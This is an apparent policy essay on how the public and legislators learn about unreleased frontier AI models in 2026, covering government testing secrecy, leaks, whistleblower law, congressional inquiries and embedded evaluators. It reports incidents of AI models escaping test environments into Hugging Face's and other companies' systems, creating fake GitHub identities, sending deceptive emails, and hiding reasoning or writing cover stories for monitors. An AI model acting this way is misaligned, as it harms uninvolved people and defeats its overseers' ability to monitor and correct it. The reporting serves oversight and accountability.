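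Even when a company plans a release, the preview comes late. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials told companies in August to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible and not to send early versions. An early version may behave differently from the one customers get, and a small group of testers can't examine every version a company trains, so testing the finished product makes sense if the purpose is to decide whether it is safe to sell.

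Government testing before release is a poor way to find out how far AI has advanced. If a company's internal models are four months ahead of its public ones and officials get a model 30 days before the public does, the company's staff have already had it for three months and are probably using something newer. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the company's newest model would have a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as the one officials had just received. Officials would be better informed than voters but still well behind the company's researchers.

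Under one reported term of the August framework, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log access in detail and limit their employees' use of it. Nolan points out that this seems to restrict companies' internal use of their own models, which most proposals for governing AI have ignored. If so, the rule resembles the waiting periods that Amodei and Patel want, but it comes too late, because a model that staff have used for three months has already done much of its work on the next one. The rule would also give companies a reason to delay submitting a model until their researchers had a replacement.

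CAISI's own agreements may do better at getting models tested before release. Its 40 evaluations included models that were still unreleased in May, though some of those may have been days from launch and others may never have been meant for sale.

### The order to stop publishing

CAISI has published some of its work. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart issued a joint report on an Anthropic model they had tested before release. In September 2025 and on 1 May 2026, it published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download.

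Then, in June, the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June, a week after the executive order. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about it. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) published, he cited the newspaper article as his evidence that CAISI had received such an instruction. Although he belongs to the president's party, he had apparently learned about the change from the press.

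Budd praised the NSA's expertise, did not object to its new role, and accepted that adversaries might steal technology. But he argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models through its DeepSeek reports. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He also read the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous and may only let the director decide which models qualify. Either way, the order provides for sharing results with companies and researchers but not with voters.

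Secrecy about test findings is clearly justified when the model is unreleased and the finding is a way to break into computers. It is much harder to justify for DeepSeek, because criminals can download the model and test it as much as they like, so they would learn little from a government report. Secrecy most hurts those who can't run such tests, such as a hospital choosing which model to install.

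The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and shares the results with the public. The comparison has limits, since a crash rating doesn't teach anyone how to cause a crash, while details of a model's attacks could help attackers. But CAISI could publish a grade for a model's hacking ability and withhold those details, just as car buyers get a rating without having to see the engineering data.

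### The August framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme for previewing models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to a framework, which the administration said it did not plan to publish.

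WilmerHale had told clients in June to expect the definition of a covered model to be a focus of agency rulemaking and consultation. But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. It reportedly covers closed models, which the public can't download, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. Several agencies would reportedly share the review. Outsiders did not know the thresholds or which trusted partners would get early access to the most powerful models.

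Critics with very different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants stronger rules, wrote that the rulebook doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in" it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" that officials were making in private. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, as her FRONTIER Act proposes, so that people could see and question the agency's work. Smaller developers and those that publish their model weights feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had approved, since the framework reportedly left open models out.

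On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but insisted that the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It added that Congress was writing laws on the same subject and needed to see how the administration's scheme worked.

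The FRONTIER Act had to specify who should test models, for how long and with what powers. Officials were already trying one set of answers, but legislators could not learn from the results. Keeping the testing arrangements secret did little to protect against hackers, who have no use for knowing which agency reviews a model or how long the review takes. Publishing a precise threshold might help a company build a model that falls just below it, but the companies officials briefed were the biggest ones, which could do this most easily.

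### The accord with the companies

By late September the public was worried enough about AI that the White House wanted to be seen to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents were worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports those figures and the pact Trump signed in response.

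On 29 September the US president signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the order leaves existing laws unchanged but directs officials to draft a new legal definition for Congress. CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows the same usage. The order provided no new information about what models can do, though the definition might one day affect which systems a law covers.

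The same day, Trump and the leaders of the largest companies signed an accord, which he posted online. The other signatories were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Their companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They also agreed to try to stop their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

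A company could keep all these promises and still tell outsiders very little. The audit covers a company's controls rather than what its models can do, and the report goes to the company's own directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might watch over it. By November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. The companies already took some of the steps or had promised them before.

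One useful sentence in the accord concedes that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law. If Congress did so, it could also require the auditors to send their reports to the government and publish a summary, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Without such a change, voters will have to rely on what the companies and the president tell them. The companies and the president are close enough to make some voters wary. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump.

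### Who CAISSI answers to

The testing office lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly held the job for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the office. Budd later wrote to both men. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information.

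On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. They were in a position to know, but nobody has published the instruction, and "informally" could mean anything from a weekly phone call to taking orders.

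Some people see an advantage in the arrangement, since an office near the president may get more attention and money. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give CAISI more of both. The arrangement may also help the executive branch respond quickly, because a finding that a model can break into banks, for example, could reach someone able to act on it the same day.

Critics worry that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But the worry is much harder to dismiss now that CAISI has stopped publishing its results, because outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what officials did about it. They couldn't tell, for example, if a model with alarming scores had gone on sale without a delay. Trump's public scorn for AI safety warnings also gives testers some reason to expect that bad news will be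 unwelcome.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Three months later, the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISSI. It said instead that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers.

### What Britain publishes

UK AISI tests many of the same models and publishes much of what it finds. It also depends on the cooperation of companies, nearly all of them American. Publishing doesn't seem to have reduced its access. In April it reported on Mythos, including the model's failures, and within weeks Anthropic let it test a newer version.

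The institute's tests in July 2026 went wrong, and the public found out. It was evaluating the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards against cyberattacks. The models left the intended targets and went after real people and organisations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. GitHub confirmed that they broke its rules.

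The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent incidents. Nobody can conclude that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely to misbehave without knowing how many times each model attempted each task. The researchers also said they didn't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real systems.

Still, the public learned something that customers were unlikely to discover, because the models behaved this way with safeguards switched off, in a setting that their makers don't sell. The institute reported that models in its own experiment had targeted people who never agreed to take part, and said it was building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Publishing also let other testers know that they should add similar protections. Government testing carries some of the risks usually associated with release, and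 a testing office that doesn't publish can more easily hide its own accidents.

This testing tells British voters less than it might seem to. The institute chooses what to publish, leaves out details that would help attackers, and can't force a company to hand over a model. Few voters read its reports, though journalists do. British officials also keep information secret when its source is classified, as they did with the cryptographic weaknesses they learned about from Washington. Even so, a US senator who wants a government's account of what an American model can do may now have to read a British one.

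### Secrets a democracy can accept

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies work only if the government keeps them secret, but citizens in a democracy need to know about a policy to judge it and hold officials to account.

If CAISI or the NSA published the questions in its classified benchmarks, companies could train their models on them, perhaps unintentionally, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of what the models can do. Some questions would also give attackers ideas. But if nobody outside the government can see the questions, voters can't tell whether the threshold for calling a model dangerous is sensible.

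Governments can reduce the conflict by keeping a secret only for a while, or by publishing the general rule and hiding the details. School examinations do both. Everyone knows the syllabus, the date and the pass mark, but nobody sees the questions in advance, and teachers use old papers for practice. Thompson considered such compromises but thought something more basic was still needed. He argued that officials may keep a policy secret only if the decision to do so is public. Citizens and their representatives can then argue about whether the secret is justified without knowing what it contains.

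American officials kept at least five kinds of secret about frontier models in 2026, and they did not treat them all the same way.

| What officials kept secret | How the public learned there was a secret | Did officials make the decision public? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for hacking ability | The June executive order | Yes |
| The August framework | Press reports of a White House meeting | Partly |
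| CAISI's evaluations from June onwards | A newspaper report | No |
| Some of the models officials rejected or pulled back | VandeHei's reporting | No |
| The cryptographic weaknesses | The NSA's warning of 2 December | Yes, months after officials knew |

The benchmarks easily pass Thompson's test because anyone can read in the order that they exist, that they are classified and who is responsible for them. A voter can object that the NSA is the wrong agency to set the threshold, as Trahan did.

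The halt on publication fails this test. No official seems to have announced or defended the decision when it was made, and senators had to work from press reports. It is also the secret with the weakest justification, since it covers some research on models that anyone can download. The two may be connected, because officials who have to announce a secret usually have to think of a reason for it, and a weak reason attracts criticism.

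The administration did not hide that it had a framework or that it would not publish it, so in a narrow sense it did what Thompson asked. People could object, and 28 organisations did. But they couldn't judge the secrecy itself, because they knew too little about the framework to say which parts needed protecting. An announcement is enough when its description tells people what kind of thing the secret is, as with a set of exam questions. "A framework for reviewing AI models" could be a harmless flow chart or a list of favoured companies. Thompson wanted deliberation, not just notice, so he would probably find the framework inadequate too. The coalition's demand, to publish the standards and structure and hide only what security requires, is a better rule for cases like this.

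Cryptography raises a different difficulty because the announcement itself did some of the damage. Once the NSA had said that AI had weakened some encryption, adversaries knew there was something to find. Officials who waited from summer to December may have wanted to give the most sensitive networks a head start rather than to hide the finding from voters. Thompson's test doesn't set a date by which officials must admit to a secret, and a delay of a few months matters much more in AI than in most subjects he could have had in mind in 1999.

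The administration could meet most of these objections without giving attackers anything useful. It could publish the number of models companies submitted each quarter, how many qualified as covered, how long each review took and how many launches officials delayed. It could also name the agencies that took part. After a model went on sale, CAISI could release a summary of its findings with the dangerous details removed, and any company that disagreed could reply.

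Under a rule that results come out six months after testing, time horizons would have roughly tripled before anybody read them, so legislators would be learning about a model far behind the frontier. But the reports would let legislators check whether officials had judged earlier models well, which is the best evidence available on whether to trust officials' judgement about models that are still secret.

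## Leaks, congressional inquiries and examiners inside the companies

Company announcements, legal filings and government tests all depend on people who may have reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders can also learn about a hidden model when employees talk without permission, when something goes wrong that a company can't easily hide, or when a company lets independent examiners in.

### What employees told Axios

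On 24 November 2026 Axios reported staff concerns at Anthropic and OpenAI about models that the public can't use. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released, and that these models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

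Readers already had good evidence that the unreleased models were powerful, since Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come out four days earlier. They learned from Axios how the people who work with these models feel about them. The public can't learn this from a release, because customers only get models that a company has decided are safe enough to sell.

The story is much vaguer than a system card. Two dozen people are a small part of companies that employ thousands, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to reporters than contented ones. Readers can't tell whether "many" means a tenth of the staff or most of it.

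The companies' replies make the central claim more credible. Neither company denied it in the statements that Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

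Politicians reacted within a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and that Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to put the subject off until next year. Chris Van Hollen wanted Congress to act, and Bernie Sanders wanted it to pause advanced AI development.

The leak drew a political reaction faster than any other route has, but the reaction consisted of statements, and Congress had passed nothing in response by early December. For some of the senators, the leak was mostly a new reason to demand what they already wanted. In September Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Van Hollen had pressed OpenAI to give federal agencies information about its models.

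Reporting from unnamed sources can also leave readers unsure whose opinion they are reading. On 25 November Axios published a separate story about a view within Anthropic that people will inevitably give up some autonomy to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI. Some of his staff may hold the view even if he rejects it, but outsiders cannot tell how common it is.

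### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 gives employees of AI companies their most specific legal protection in the United States. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

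The Act covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer outside the safety teams who sees a model do a month of her work overnight. An older California law protects nearly all employees, but only if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. Companies can legally keep an extremely capable model secret, so an employee who tells voters how capable a model is, without alleging a crime or a catastrophe, has almost no protection.

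Anthropic's staff gained another way to report concerns when the company went public in November. Federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, a supervisor or a member of Congress. A researcher who thinks that Anthropic has misled investors about a model's risks could take her evidence to a senator. The protection applies only to harm to investors.

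In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Earlier that year reporters had revealed that OpenAI told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report dangers from AI even when no law forbids them, but Congress has not passed it.

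Little in American law protects an employee who talks to a reporter. The European Union's whistleblower directive, by contrast, can protect workers who go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger or if the authorities fail to act on a report. The directive probably does little for staff in San Francisco, where most of the relevant employees work.

Some employees avoid the problem by leaving. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought the two companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that his resignation was part of why senators wrote to OpenAI two days later. But an employee can resign from a company only once, and their knowledge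 of its newest model starts to go out of date as soon as they leave.

### The Hugging Face breach

Another reason for the senators to write was OpenAI's disclosure in July that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. One was the unreleased model that OpenAI has never named. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic's agents had also reached outsiders' systems, reportedly those of three companies, and relays a Reuters report that OpenAI had switched off monitoring during some earlier tests.

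On 10 August House Democrats sent a letter to OpenAI with 29 signatures and one to Anthropic with 22, though some members may have signed both. They asked how the models had escaped, how OpenAI had monitored them and what Anthropic had changed since. The letters contained 23 numbered questions, due by 24 August, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). One question, which a legislator would probably not have thought to ask before the breach, was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints.

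A third letter asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings at which chief executives would testify under oath. Stanciuc points out that Johnson was the one who mattered, since members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive.

Republicans had more power to act. A month later, on 10 September, Republican Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management, opened an investigation and demanded details from Altman. The same day, Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge its models' risks. OpenAI's spokesperson called the breach a warning about increasingly capable AI, and said the company had already investigated it extensively and published a detailed report.

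According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI let two outside evaluators investigate the attack. METR has published an independent investigation of how the AI agents reasoned and worked together, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. Within about ten weeks, legislators and voters could read more about how this unreleased model behaved than California's disclosure law would ever have given them.

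Outsiders learned what the model could do because it attacked another company. Accidents give a skewed picture, because they expose models that misbehave where somebody can notice but reveal little about a well-behaved model that is changing how fast its maker works. If companies get better at containing their models, outsiders will learn less from accidents.

### What Congress can compel

A congressional committee has stronger powers than anyone else outside the executive branch. It can subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath, as long as it has a legitimate legislative purpose. A company can't refuse merely because the answers are trade secrets, and the right against self-incrimination protects only individuals. Lying to a committee during an investigation is a federal crime, although the law probably doesn't cover a misleading answer to a letter from members of the minority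 party.

Committees can also publish what they find. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into the record of his subcommittee. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for the reading. Unlike METR and the assessors at OpenAI, a committee that obtained a company's internal test scores could release them over the company's objections, limited mainly by the rules of its own chamber.

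A committee would still need to know what to ask for. It can demand existing records, but it can't order a company to run a new test or report every quarter unless Congress passes a law. Nobody has tested whether a subpoena could make a company let congressional staff use an unreleased model. Even if it could, few committees have staff who know how to draw out a model's full abilities.

Enforcement is also slow when a company resists. A chamber can vote to hold a witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to a president who opposes AI regulation. The Senate can go to court instead. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified advertising site that it suspected of helping sex traffickers. The full Senate voted unanimously to enforce the subpoena, and in August 2016, ten months after it was issued, a judge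 ordered him to comply. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons grow almost sevenfold in ten months.

AI companies may well cooperate sooner, because their executives want Congress to like them. The bigger delay in 2026 was political. Democrats will run both chambers from January 2027, and only then will the members who wrote in August be able to demand answers, almost five months after they first asked. Time horizons will have grown about two and a half times by then. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and a Democrat will decide whether to continue his investigation.

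A congressional inquiry is a good way to find out what happened with a model that outsiders already know about. Its findings are accurate when the committee has documents and competent staff, but it usually starts after a leak or an accident and depends on which party holds the majority.

### METR at Anthropic

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testers need to be inside a company while it is building a model. It says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on whether a company's monitors cover everything its models do, which nobody can test from a model alone.

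Examiners looked at unreleased models before any of them worked full-time inside a company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to several companies' most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report in which it could include only the non-public facts that the companies approved. Unlike rules that apply only at launch, METR's exercise is meant to be repeated periodically whether or not anyone releases a model.

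In September Amodei promised to go further and give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

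On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside a company, an assessment of how much Anthropic was speeding up. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

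The public got the conclusion only a week after METR's staff finished, but did not get most of the evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Redaction does the most harm in such cases because readers can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

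A companion review shows more clearly what an examiner can add. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

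Anthropic's public statement was probably true, and a law against false statements would not have applied to it. Only someone who had read both versions could show how little "not yet" meant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Voters learned this 113 days after 15 July, about as long as time horizons now take to double.

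NPR reports that METR's findings led some people in the field to call for new rules on using AI to build more powerful AI. They appear to have been specialists. Most voters are probably less alarmed by a figure for how much faster a company improves its benchmark scores than by a story about frightened employees.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

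Each assessor has its own project. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute, will help find problems during training. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and manipulation.

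| Examiner | Who can see the findings first | What can limit the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Redactions of non-public information, which METR can disclose |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Redactions and requests to delay publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | The same, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI and its foundation's safety committee | The same, and no results on internal-only models |
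| Goodfire | OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | The same, and Goodfire chooses which lessons to publish as work goes on |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only on released models. Voters will therefore not see Transluce's results on models they can't try themselves. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

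OpenAI may ask for time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix findings among the company's principles for assessors. This is reasonable for a security hole, since publishing at once would help attackers, but it is hard to see why a finding about a model's capabilities would need fixing first. Transluce's six weeks began in early December and Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March, so their main reports will appear in 2027.

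The limits on talking to employees may be a bigger obstacle than the redactions. NPR reports that OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

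An examiner who could talk freely to staff would give worried employees a legal alternative to calling a reporter. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who hasn't been approved would identify herself to her employer by trying to talk to an examiner. Mills's sources got more anonymity from Axios than they could have from OpenAI's programme.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired him that autumn, along with two colleagues who worked on safety, so he isn't neutral. But the terms support his main point, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to employee-like access.

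### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI company employees, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed such ties and says that it works from a research centre that hosts some laboratory staff.

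The objection that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority is right. An American national bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave. The law lets them examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find a serious problem, regulators can order the bank to change its conduct, fine it and remove its executives. METR, by contrast, can ask Anthropic for a document and, if Anthropic refuses, tell the public.

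The objection about independence is harder to settle. People who understand frontier models well enough to examine them have often worked or lived near the people who build them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs access to their models. Accenture's independence is easier to question. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators.

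Bank examiners, though, are a poor model for informing voters. They report to their agency, and a bank normally may not reveal even its own supervisory rating. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its examiners had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The examiners had better access than METR has, and their agency had the power to act, but it was too slow. Depositors and the rest of the public didn't know about the findings, so they couldn't press the agency to hurry.

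METR can publish its conclusions but can't enforce them, which is nearly the reverse of a bank examiner's position. If Congress copied bank supervision completely, officials would learn much more about internal models, but voters might learn less than they do from METR now. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by giving licensed assessors a legal right to see a company's systems and requiring the company to publish a redacted report.

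GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Companies could accept all of this now without a law, but they could also withdraw it later. Outsiders would then again have to wait for an employee to talk or a model to escape.

Giving more outsiders access also creates security risks. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that knows several rival companies' secrets is an attractive target, and a serious leak from one would give every company a good excuse to refuse outsiders access.
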